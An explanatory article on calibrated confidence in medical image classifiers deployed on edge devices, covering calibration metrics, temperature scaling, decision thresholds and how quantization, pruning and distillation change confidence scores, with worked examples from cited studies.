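# Calibrated Confidence in Medical Image Classifiers That Run on Edge Devices

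## What a confidence score says and why it matters in diagnosis

A medical image classifier is a computer program that sorts images, such as mammograms, chest X-rays or photographs of cells under a microscope, into categories such as "benign" and "malignant". For each image, it produces a label and a confidence, which is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the label is correct. Nearly all such classifiers are now neural networks, programs whose output depends on a large set of numerical weights that developers fit to labelled examples.

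Many medical image classifiers run on edge devices, such as a phone, a handheld scanner, a computer attached to a microscope or a small offline box in a screening van. The image stays where the patient is, and the answer comes within seconds. Developers often have to shrink a model to fit such hardware, which can change its confidence scores even when its accuracy barely changes.

Clinicians and software act on the score as well as the label. A clinic may biopsy everyone above a certain figure, and a device may pass an image to a pathologist when confidence is low. Such rules work as intended only if the numbers are calibrated, which means that stated confidence agrees with how often the answers are right. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 should be right nine times in ten. (Tuberculosis programmes and the engineers who shrink models both use the word "calibration" for other procedures of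 their own.)

### From raw outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, which can be of any size and either sign. For a task with several classes the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

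A task with only two classes, disease or no disease, needs a single logit z, and the sigmoid function does the conversion:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of disease, p, of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95. A patient with p = 0.03 gets the answer "no disease" with a confidence of 0.97.

Both formulas guarantee numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, but not that those numbers match how often the classifier is right in the clinic. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deep network got more images right, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, so it was overconfident. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies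 almost all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the error measure by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, and a large network has the capacity to keep doing this for a long time.

### Measuring the gap

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p for every value of p. A finite set of test images can't verify this exactly, because few images get identical confidence scores. Researchers therefore group predictions with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the fraction of its predictions that are correct.

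A reliability diagram plots those groups, with mean confidence along the bottom and the share of correct answers up the side. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Medical statisticians draw the same kind of plot with the predicted risk of disease along the bottom and the observed rate up the side. To draw one well, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without.

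The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the groups, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (group size / all predictions) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Take 100 predictions that fall into two groups.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
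| 40 | 0.70 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.4 × 0.00 = 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.09, or 9%. All of it comes from the high-confidence group, whose answers are wrong four times as often as expected from their confidence scores.

ECE has well-known weaknesses. Its value depends on how the analyst groups the predictions, and it does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. A model can also score well on ECE without being useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns every patient the overall rate of disease, which is perfectly calibrated but does not help in deciding whom to treat.

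The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), so lower is better. If the table describes a two-class task and every prediction has exactly its group's mean confidence, the Brier score is 0.194. Lowering the first group's confidence from 0.95 to the calibrated 0.80 would reduce it to 0.180. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities score better on average than any others. But a Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how common the disease is. A model that gives everyone the overall rate of disease scores 0.25 when half the patients are ill and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is.

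### Ranking patients is a different skill

Medical AI papers usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also AUROC), most prominently. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Statisticians call this ranking ability discrimination.

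The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make every woman appear to be at almost no risk but leave the AUC unchanged. The real model also underestimated risk, though far less. Among 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than the sum of its probabilities.

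Two British models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease show how poor calibration can affect treatment. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues report that the models had nearly equal AUCs when researchers tested them on two million patients, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, almost twice as many as the 110 QRISK2 would select.

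### What calibration leaves open about one patient

Calibration is a property of a score over many patients. If 100 people each have a calibrated risk of 10%, about ten of them have the disease, but nobody can tell from the score which ten. The 10% is also uncertain for any one person, because another reasonable model might have given that person 30%.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how large this second doubt can be. They trained 59,400 models to predict ovarian cancer, varying the type of model, the tumour measurement method, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients, then ran them all on the same 100 women. Even with 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95% of a woman's risk estimates spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.99 for one woman. Yet the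 average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93, and calibration for the group hardly changed. At a 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a given patient.

A score of 7% on a calibrated device is reliable for the group of patients who get that score, but much less certain for any one of them, so small differences near a threshold deserve little weight. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk were 5% or more. The fitted equation put his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over plausible versions of the equation gave 4.7%, which reversed the advice.

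### Temperature scaling

The commonest repair for a miscalibrated classifier leaves the network alone and divides its logits by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax or sigmoid:

calibrated probabilities = softmax(z / T), or sigmoid(z / T) for two classes

A temperature T above 1 softens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. Developers run the trained model on labelled images it did not see in training and choose the T that makes the true labels most probable. The search takes a fraction of a second. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that if a device outputs only probabilities, raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result. The paper traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used such a factor in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

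In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It cannot correct every error, as the 100 predictions in the table show. The best-fitting T, about 1.96, lowers 0.95 to 0.82, close to that group's actual accuracy of 0.80, but it also lowers 0.70 to 0.61, and that group was already well calibrated. The ECE falls only from 0.09 to about 0.05.

In a two-class task, temperature scaling never changes how patients rank by score, so the AUC stays the same. If patient A has a higher logit than patient B, then z_A/T is higher than z_B/T for any positive T, and the sigmoid preserves that order. With three or more classes, each image keeps its predicted class, but two images can swap places in a ranking by confidence. For example, logits of (10, 8, 0) give a confidence of 0.88 and logits of (3, 0, 0) give 0.91, but at T = 2 the first becomes 0.73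 and the second 0.69. This matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which images a person should check first.

Medical datasets are often small, and when T is fitted on too few images, the model may classify all of them correctly. The best T is then zero, which turns every confidence into 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest restricting T to values of at least 1, so that the scaled model is never more confident than the original.

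### From a probability to a biopsy

The safety case for calibration comes from decision theory. Suppose a patient has probability p of cancer. A needless biopsy, the false alarm, has cost C_fp, and a missed cancer has cost C_fn. "Cost" here covers harm of every kind, measured against the right decision for the same patient. The expected cost of a biopsy is (1 − p) × C_fp, because the biopsy is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. The expected cost of sending the patient home is p × C_fn. The biopsy is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, that is, when

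p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio of harms from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it, which means he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. People weigh these harms differently. When the ADNEX researchers consulted clinicians in several countries, the reasonable thresholds for extensive ovarian surgery ranged from 5% to 40%.

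Suppose a model outputs 3% for a group of patients whose true rate of cancer is 8%. The clinic's threshold is 5%, so it sends them home and misses 80 cancers per 1,000 patients. That threshold counts one missed cancer as equal to 19 needless biopsies, so the 80 misses equal 80 × 19 = 1,520 needless biopsies. Biopsying all 1,000 patients would have caused 920. If the true rate had been 3%, sending them home would have been right, since 30 misses equal 570 needless biopsies and biopsying everyone would have caused 970. The threshold and the clinic's use of it were correct, so the harm came entirely from the model's underestimate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a similar real case, a study by Nam and colleagues of a prostate model that underestimated the risk of cancer. Following that model would have served patients worse than biopsying every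 man at elevated risk.

The position of a calibration error matters as much as its size. If the biopsy threshold is 5%, raising a score from 60% to 80% doesn't change the decision. Flores and colleagues observe that a model only needs to place each score on the correct side of the threshold, although it needs calibration over a wider range when the rate of disease is uncertain. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) applies this idea to photographs of skin lesions, using a version of temperature scaling that focuses on the range of scores where decisions are likely to change.

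ECE can be low despite such an error. Suppose the 1,000 patients above were part of a screening round of 20,000 and the scores of the other 19,000 were perfectly calibrated. The ECE would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, which would usually be considered excellent, but the 80 patients with cancer would still be sent home.

### Why the bedside raises the stakes

In a large hospital, a radiologist usually looks at the same X-ray as the software, and a pathologist with a doubtful slide can order another stain or ask a colleague, so someone can overrule a wrong score. A village clinic with a handheld scanner may have no second reader, which is often why the clinic bought it. Clinicians also act on the result quickly. A patient may leave within minutes with treatment or reassurance, and a surgeon who sends tissue to the laboratory during an operation decides how much more to remove when the result comes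 back.

Designers can have the device refer a case to a person or a larger model when its confidence is too low. Overconfidence undermines this safeguard. If a device with the scores in the table refers every case below 0.90, it refers 40 cases and keeps the other 60. Its scores imply that three of those 60 are wrong, but 12 are, and none of these errors is reviewed.

A well-calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, tested leukaemia classifiers on blood-cell images from 28 patients who were not in the training data. After temperature scaling, the best classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.033, but it still labelled a third of the normal cells malignant.

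Edge devices also tend to be used where disease is rarer than in the data used to develop their classifiers. Developers often train on equal numbers of sick and healthy cases. If a classifier is calibrated on such a set, a score of 0.90 means the odds of disease are 9 to 1. In a screening population where one person in 100 is ill, and where images of each group look like those in the balanced set, the odds shrink by a factor of 99 and the probability of disease is about 8%. A health worker who reads "90%" off the screen then overestimates that probability by a factor of more than ten.

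### The objection: just move the cut-off

A sceptic could argue that calibrated probabilities are unnecessary if a model ranks patients well, because a clinic can choose a cut-off that works for the uncalibrated scores. Tuberculosis programmes do this with scores from X-ray software.

The sceptic is partly right. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that shifting the cut-off on a miscalibrated score leads to decisions just as good as recalibrating the score and using the textbook threshold, provided that the true rate of disease never falls as the score rises. For example, after temperature scaling with T = 2, the patients who score above 5% are exactly those whose raw scores were above 0.28%, so a clinic could use either rule and biopsy the same people.

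In *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026) left their network's scores uncalibrated and chose a new threshold on a separate set of 4,134 cell images. On the test images, the network missed 61 of 2,067 infected cells with the new threshold and 177 with the default of 0.5. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised the F2 score, which gives more weight to finding infected cells than to avoiding false alarms. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing thresholds by optimising a statistic, arguing that a threshold should come from the medical consequences of each kind of error. The F2 score includes no estimate of the consequences of a missed infection or an unnecessary treatment in a given clinic.

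Shifting the cut-off also saves less work than it seems to. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that it takes the same labelled cases as recalibrating, because someone still has to learn what the raw scores correspond to in real patients. The shifted cut-off then suits only one decision rule. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) argues that a calibrated score suits every later rule, so the same device can work for a patient whose threshold is 5% and another whose threshold is 40%. Doctors can also read a calibrated score directly, whereas a raw score of 0.28% that stands for a 5% risk would falsely reassure them.

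A classifier may give the same 8% score to two groups of patients whose actual risks are 2% and 14%. That score can be perfectly calibrated on average, but neither adjusting the temperature nor changing the cut-off can separate the patients who need a biopsy from those who do not.

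## Fitting a classifier onto a small device

*Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (Nguyen and Hy, 2026) gives three reasons why many clinics do not send their images over the internet to a large computer, which would let them avoid small hardware. Rural hospitals and clinics in poorer countries often lack a fast connection or even steady electricity. Privacy rules restrict what data can leave the building, and removing a patient's name from a scan may not hide their identity, since face recognition has matched faces reconstructed from MRI scans to people with up to 83% accuracy. In robot-assisted surgery or bedside ultrasound, a delay of a few hundred milliseconds can disrupt the procedure, and a network connection cannot reliably keep delays below that.

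Small hardware is also cheap. The Jetson Orin Nano Super, a computer board with a built-in graphics processor, costs $249. In *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026) calculate that the price of ten powerful desktop graphics cards (RTX 3090s) would buy about 40 of these boards.

### What the hardware allows

A network's weights usually come out of training as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), which take four bytes each, so a million weights fill 4 MB. The survey *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) describes a tissue classifier of 0.391 MB, while Virchow2, a large pathology model with 631 million weights, needs about 2.5 GB. The Jetson board has 8 GB of memory, which must also hold the operating system and the intermediate results for each image.

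Power is the next limit. The Jetson board is rated at 25 watts, while the Edge TPU, a Google accelerator chip for neural networks, has a nominal power of 2 watts. *Physics at the Edge* (2026), a comparison of processors on neutrino-detector images, estimates that the Edge TPU uses 5 to 15 times less energy per image than a desktop graphics card, not counting the computer the chip plugs into. The gap narrows when the graphics card processes 128 images together. The Edge TPU accepts only one image at a time, which suits a bedside device.

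Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and a phone or scanner that gets too hot slows its processor down. Bench tests can miss this slowdown when they use cooling that a sealed handheld may lack. *A Case Study on Energy-Efficient Edge AI Crack Segmentation* (2026), for example, actively cooled its Raspberry Pi computers and gave the Edge TPU a metal heat sink.

Low-power chips also support only some kinds of calculation. *A Case Study of Quantizing Convolutional Neural Networks for Fast Disease Diagnosis* (Garifulla, Shin and colleagues, 2021) tested breast-ultrasound classifiers on the Snapdragon 865, a phone processor whose neural accelerator speeds up only 8-bit arithmetic. A network converted to 8-bit integers (INT8) ran about 33 times faster on the accelerator than the 32-bit floating-point (FP32) original on the phone's main processor. A 16-bit version was barely faster than the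 original because the phone converted its numbers back to 32 bits. Going below 8 bits can fail for a similar reason. *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an object detector whose 4-bit version was only simulated because the microcontroller had no 4-bit routines.

The number of calculations in a network is a poor guide to its speed. Nguyen and Hy attribute much of the delay on small devices to moving data in and out of memory. *DDSNet* (Huang, Son and Xiong, 2025) timed several networks on a board with a small neural accelerator. SqueezeNet, a compact network, needs 0.75 billion operations per image, and the larger ResNet needs 1.82 billion. Yet SqueezeNet took 7.4 milliseconds on the accelerator and ResNet took 5.3. On the board's main processor, SqueezeNet was faster. The researchers could not convert a third network, VGG, for the accelerator.

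### Quantization: scale and zero point

Quantization replaces each FP32 number with one of a small set of evenly spaced values. With b bits there are 2^b of them, so 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Two constants link the integer q that the chip stores to the real number x that it stands for. The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0:

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

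z = round(−min / s)

q = round(x / s) + z, limited to the integers from 0 to 2^b − 1

recovered x = s × (q − z)

Suppose the values in one layer of a network run from −6 to 6, and one of them is 1.3.

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 12 / 255 = 0.047 | 12 / 15 = 0.8 |
| Zero point | 128 | 8 |
| Integer stored for 1.3 | 28 + 128 = 156 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Value recovered | 1.318 | 1.6 |
| Largest rounding error (half a step) | 0.024 | 0.4 |

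If 1.3 were the final logit in a two-class task, the 4-bit version would raise the confidence from 0.79 to 0.83. Zero is always recovered exactly, which matters because many networks pad image edges with zeros.

The gain in speed comes from the arithmetic that follows. A layer mostly multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Engineers usually give the weights a range that is symmetric around zero, so that their zero point is 0. The sum then becomes

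Σ (weight × input) ≈ s_w × s_x × Σ q_w × (q_x − z_x)

where w marks the weights and x the inputs. The chip does the whole sum in integers and applies the two scales once at the end.

### Range setting

A developer can read the range of the weights from the trained model, but the range of a layer's outputs depends on the image. In range setting, the developer runs sample images through the FP32 model, records the values at each layer and uses them to set the scales and zero points. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) used 500 training images for this step. The samples need no labels, unlike the images for temperature scaling. Engineers call this step "calibration" and the samples a "calibration dataset", so even frequent use of the word in a paper doesn't mean that anyone tested the model's confidence scores.

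The simplest rule sets the range to the smallest and largest values recorded, but one unusual image can make that range too wide. If a stain artefact stretched the range in the example to between −60 and 60, the 8-bit step would grow to 0.47, ten times coarser for every other image. A range that is too narrow clips large values, so a 9 in a layer limited to 6 becomes 6. Huang and colleagues look for a compromise by trying many scales, keeping the one that best preserves the distribution of the layer's outputs, and then fine-tuning it to make the outputs before and after conversion as similar as possible.

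Poor range setting can distort confidence. Garifulla and colleagues found that their INT8 networks were more confident than the originals. They attribute this mainly to inaccurate scales, which result when the sample images are not representative. The problem was hard to notice from accuracy alone, which fell by half a percentage point in each of three networks, or one image in a test set of 200.

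### Quantizing after training or during it

Quantizing a finished model takes minutes and needs only the range-setting images, but it can reduce accuracy, particularly in large models whose weights are widely spread, as *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) notes. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the network is still learning, so that the weights adapt to it. Training follows the slope of the error, but the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so developers round the numbers when computing the prediction and ignore the rounding when computing the slopes.

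Training can also set the range. Lavaei, Beigzad and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices*, cap each layer's outputs at a limit that the training adjusts along with the weights. Alali, Roohi and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling Intelligent IoTs for Histopathology Image Analysis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a small network at 32 bits, then continued training at 8, 4 or 2 bits. On colour images of colorectal polyps, the 4-bit version got 77% right and the 32-bit version 76%. However, quantization-aware training takes much more computing and needs the labelled training images, which a hospital that buys a finished device is unlikely to have.

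### Pruning and distillation

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Developers score the weights, often by absolute value, remove the lowest-scoring ones and may then train the rest further to recover accuracy. Scattered zeros save time only if the device's software can skip them. Structured pruning avoids this problem by deleting whole channels (the parallel sets of outputs that a layer computes), which leaves a smaller, ordinary network. Das and colleagues cite a project that used this method to make an image classifier up to three times smaller and 2.2 times faster on a Jetson Nano, an older Jetson board. But in their own tests on language models, structured pruning made the final file 21% to 49% larger, because the trimmed layers no longer fitted the fixed blocks in which the file format packs its numbers.

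Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher". A label might identify a tissue patch only as tumour, while the teacher's output might be 0.90 tumour, 0.08 inflamed and 0.02 normal, which also shows what else the patch resembles. Developers usually divide the teacher's logits by a temperature above 1 to give the smaller probabilities more influence, then train the student to match both the softened probabilities and the true labels. Some students instead learn to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of an image. A student that copies probabilities may also copy the teacher's overconfidence. According to *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, no one has studied whether good calibration passes from teacher to student and then survives conversion to INT8.

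### A cell-microscopy network on a phone

In *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy*, Arafat and Poudel (2025) applied most of these steps to a network called CFU-Net. CFU-Net is a segmentation network, not a classifier. It marks which pixels belong to cell nuclei, and a separate program measures those nuclei for signs of early cancer.

To set the quantization ranges, the researchers ran 500 training images through the FP32 network and recorded the smallest and largest values at each layer. They also replaced functions that INT8 hardware handles badly. For example, they approximated the smooth sigmoid curve with five straight-line segments that stayed within 0.01 of it. An error of 0.01 hardly matters for a probability near 0.5, but it is a fifth of a 5% decision threshold.

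Converting from 32-bit to 8-bit values reduced the file from 122.0 MB to 30.6 MB, about the expected factor of four, but speed improved less.

| Device | Number format | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor | FP32 | 0.24 s |
| Desktop processor | INT8 | 0.15 s |
| iPhone 14 Pro | INT8 | 0.18 s |
| Jetson Nano | INT8 | 0.45 s |

Arafat and Poudel measure accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the true one, divided by the sum of their areas. On computer-generated images, quantization lowered the score only slightly, from 0.9879 to 0.9873. On 20 real images, the network scored 0.9421. The paper also reports an average of 0.968 on synthetic test images of the same type, but doesn't explain why this differs from 0.9879. The difference is many times larger than the reported loss from quantization.

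The Dice score does not measure calibration. It depends only on the final outline, so it stays the same when a nucleus pixel's probability rises from 0.51 to 0.99. *Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) makes this objection and proposes that developers who compress a model also limit how much its ECE may worsen. Arafat and Poudel state that they report calibration curves for all their classification tasks, but their paper contains none.

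### A slide classifier for low-power hardware

LitePath, built by Cai and colleagues, classifies whole microscope slides. A digitised slide contains tens of thousands of small patches, and a conventional system runs a large network on every one. To reduce this computation, LitePath uses a smaller network with about 22 million weights, which the researchers distilled from three large pathology models, including Virchow2, by training it on 190 million patches to reproduce their internal representations. It also runs every patch through the first stage of this network but only a selected subset through the rest. Some of the selected patches are evenly spaced, and for some tasks a small scoring network adds others that look informative. A final network combines the results into one prediction for the slide.

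On the Jetson Orin Nano Super, LitePath processed 208 artificial slides an hour, each with 30,000 patches, while Virchow2 processed 1.99. That is about 5,000 slides a day against 48, and the researchers put a large hospital's daily load at 3,000. They used 16-bit numbers, so 8-bit rounding did not contribute to the speedup. They also report that 40 boards would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours to process 3,000 slides. That figure equals the boards' rated power multiplied by the running time, so it appears to be calculated rather than measured.

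Across 37 groups of test cases, LitePath kept 99.71% of Virchow2's average AUC. One task was to predict whether lung cancer had spread to the lymph nodes from frozen sections, the quickly prepared slides that pathologists examine during an operation. LitePath's AUC on this task was 0.773 and Virchow2's was 0.749, but LitePath's uncertainty range of 0.644 to 0.885 is too wide to show which was better. These figures don't measure calibration, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases.

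### What the papers measure

Other papers on small medical classifiers also concentrate on size, speed and accuracy.

| Work | Images | Size | Speed or energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garifulla and colleagues | Breast ultrasound | 74.1 MB to 18.6 MB | About 33 times faster on the accelerator | 87.0% to 86.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Lymph-node tissue patches | 0.84 MB before conversion | 488 ms to 4.6 ms | 89.6% |
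| Alali and colleagues | Lymph-node tissue patches | Not given | Energy estimated by software | 84% at 32 bits, 85% at 8 bits |
| Lavaei and colleagues | Endoscopy | Reduction claimed, no figure | Gain claimed, no figure | 79.05% |

None of the four papers reports an ECE or a reliability diagram. Garifulla and colleagues come closest, as they noticed the rise in confidence by plotting each network's outputs before and after conversion.

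Huang and colleagues also compare outputs, reporting a cosine similarity above 0.98 between the original and quantized outputs of every network they converted. This measure can miss a rise in confidence because it compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. If quantization doubled a pair of logits from (1, −1) to (2, −2), the similarity would be 1, while the confidence would rise from 0.88 to 0.98. Comparing the probabilities instead of the logits would give a similarity of 0.993, still above 0.98.

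## Colorectal tissue patches at 8 and 4 bits

In *On Calibration of Modern Quantized Efficient Neural Networks*, Kuang and Wong (2023) converted three small image classifiers to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers and computed the ECE at each setting, which those papers had not done. They also tested whether temperature scaling could correct the resulting miscalibration.

Kuang and Wong took some of their images from PathMNIST, a public collection of about 107,000 patches cut from microscope slides of colorectal cancer. Each patch belongs to one of nine tissue classes and measures 28 × 28 pixels, which removes much of the detail a pathologist would look for. The other images came from CIFAR-100, which has 32 × 32 photographs in 100 classes. Kuang and Wong adapted ShuffleNetV2, GhostNet-VGG and MobileOne, all based on designs for phones, to these small images.

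They trained each network at full precision and then converted it without further training. One version used 8 bits for both the weights and the layer outputs, another used 4 bits for the weights only, and the smallest used 4 bits for both. To set the ranges, they ran 1,024 random training images through the network, and repeated each conversion three times, using a new sample each time. All the arithmetic ran at 8 bits, so the experiment measured how coarser rounding affects the answers but not how much time it saves.

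### Accuracy and calibration worsened together

Kuang and Wong plot their results without printing the values. On the tissue patches, the higher-precision versions were accurate, confident and well calibrated. As the number of bits fell, the error rate and the ECE rose together. With 4-bit weights and layer outputs, all three networks did badly on both measures and both sets of images.

GhostNet-VGG held up best. ShuffleNetV2 and MobileOne already deteriorated on tissue patches when only the weights were reduced to 4 bits. Good calibration before conversion did not guarantee good calibration afterwards. On the photographs, the full-precision MobileOne was the best calibrated of the three networks, but its quantized versions were very poorly calibrated.

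Temperature scaling worked well on most of the photograph classifiers, but MobileOne with 4-bit weights remained poorly calibrated. Scaling helped less on the tissue patches, especially where the gap between confidence and accuracy was very large. When weights and layer outputs both had 4 bits, large gaps remained after scaling.

This was a short preliminary study with thumbnail images and three networks. Negrão, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Quantização Guiada pela Lei de Benford*, later tested 4-bit weights on PathMNIST patches of 224 × 224 pixels. Their ResNet-50 network shrank from 89.5 MB to 11.5 MB. The accuracy it kept depended on how they spaced the 16 available values, and two spacings differed by about four points in F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. They report no ECE, so their results on larger patches don't show how 4-bit weights affect calibration.

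### How rounding changes a confidence score

Suppose a network's two largest outputs for a patch are 2.0 for tumour and 1.2 for inflamed tissue, and the other classes are negligible. The margin, which is the difference between the two largest outputs, is 0.8, so the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. Quantization adds a small error to each output.

| Error in tumour output | Error in inflamed output | New outputs | Confidence | Label |
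|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.4 | 2.4 and 1.6 | 0.69 | Tumour |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | 2.4 and 0.8 | 0.83 | Tumour |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.50 | Tie |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 and 1.7 | 0.55 | Inflamed |

An error of 0.4 in each output can therefore move the confidence anywhere between 0.50 and 0.83. The label stays the same except at an exact tie, so an accuracy test doesn't detect the error. But a device that refers every patch with confidence below 0.60 may or may not refer this one, depending on the error.

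*Reliability-Preserving Compression for Deployable Medical Image Segmentation* gives a short proof that rounding can change the uncertainty without changing the label. If the two outputs are a and 0, and rounding moves each toward the other by δ, the margin falls from a to a − 2δ. The label stays the same as long as δ is less than a/2, but the probabilities always become more even.

Rounding errors build up from layer to layer. Each layer rounds its weights and outputs and passes inexact values to the next layer, which multiplies them and rounds again. For a given range, a 4-bit step is 17 times as wide as an 8-bit step.

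Kuang and Wong gave each channel's weights a separate scale, but used one scale for all the outputs of a layer. If that shared range runs from −6 to 6, a channel whose outputs lie between −0.3 and 0.3 can still take 13 values at 8 bits. At 4 bits the step is 0.8, so the channel's outputs all round to zero and later layers get no information from it. This may be why 4-bit layer outputs did more harm than 4-bit weights.

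Kuang and Wong suspect that depthwise-separable layers cause the fragility of ShuffleNetV2 and MobileOne, citing earlier evidence that these layers accumulate larger quantization errors. An ordinary convolutional layer combines all its input channels at once. With a 3 × 3 filter and 64 channels, each output is a sum of 576 products, and many of their rounding errors cancel. A depthwise-separable layer saves computation by filtering each channel separately, so each sum has only 9 products and fewer errors cancel. It then mixes the channels in a second step, which adds another round of rounding.

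The errors can raise or lower confidence. For example, if the full-precision network has a margin of zero on a group of patches, its confidence is 0.50, which is well calibrated if it is right half the time. If rounding randomly moves each margin to +0.8 or −0.8, the converted network becomes overconfident, because its confidence rises to 0.69 on every patch but it is still right only half the time. Clipping can lower confidence without changing how likely the answer is to be right. If the range ends at 6, outputs of 9 and 4 become 6 and 4, and the confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.88.

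### Which answers flip

A flip occurs when the converted model gives a different label from the original. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* that the top two labels swap places only if the runner-up's error exceeds the leader's error by more than the margin. The label therefore cannot change if every error is smaller in size than half the margin, because the leader loses less than half the margin and any rival gains less than half. In the example above, the margin is 0.8, so errors below 0.4 cannot change the label.

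Flips should therefore concentrate among the least confident answers. Xia, Ha and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in image classifiers in *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks*. They kept the layer outputs at 8 bits and reduced the weights step by step from 8 bits to 4. The low-confidence predictions changed first, and most of the changes did not add errors because many of those predictions were already wrong. Confident, mostly correct predictions began to flip only with coarser weights, and the error rate then rose faster.

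Overconfidence can therefore protect accuracy. Suppose two networks each change 100 answers that had a confidence of about 0.60 on the 7,180 test patches of PathMNIST, and half of the wrong answers among them change to the right class.

| | Calibrated network | Overconfident network |
|---|---|---|
| Right before conversion | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that become right | 20 | 30 |
| Net loss of right answers | 40 | 10 |
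| Fall in accuracy | 0.56 points | 0.14 points |

The overconfident network looks more robust, although both networks changed the diagnosis for 100 patches. Xia and colleagues saw a similar contrast between two networks. As more answers with a confidence above 0.5 flipped, the error rate rose faster in the better-calibrated one. They caution that the two networks are hard to compare because the same number of bits produces different amounts of rounding error in each. MobileOne's collapse on the photographs fits their account, since it was the best calibrated at full precision, but its depthwise-separable layers could also explain it.

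Xia and colleagues warn that training methods that improve calibration might make a network's accuracy less robust to quantization. Temperature scaling avoids this conflict because developers fit it to a finished network.

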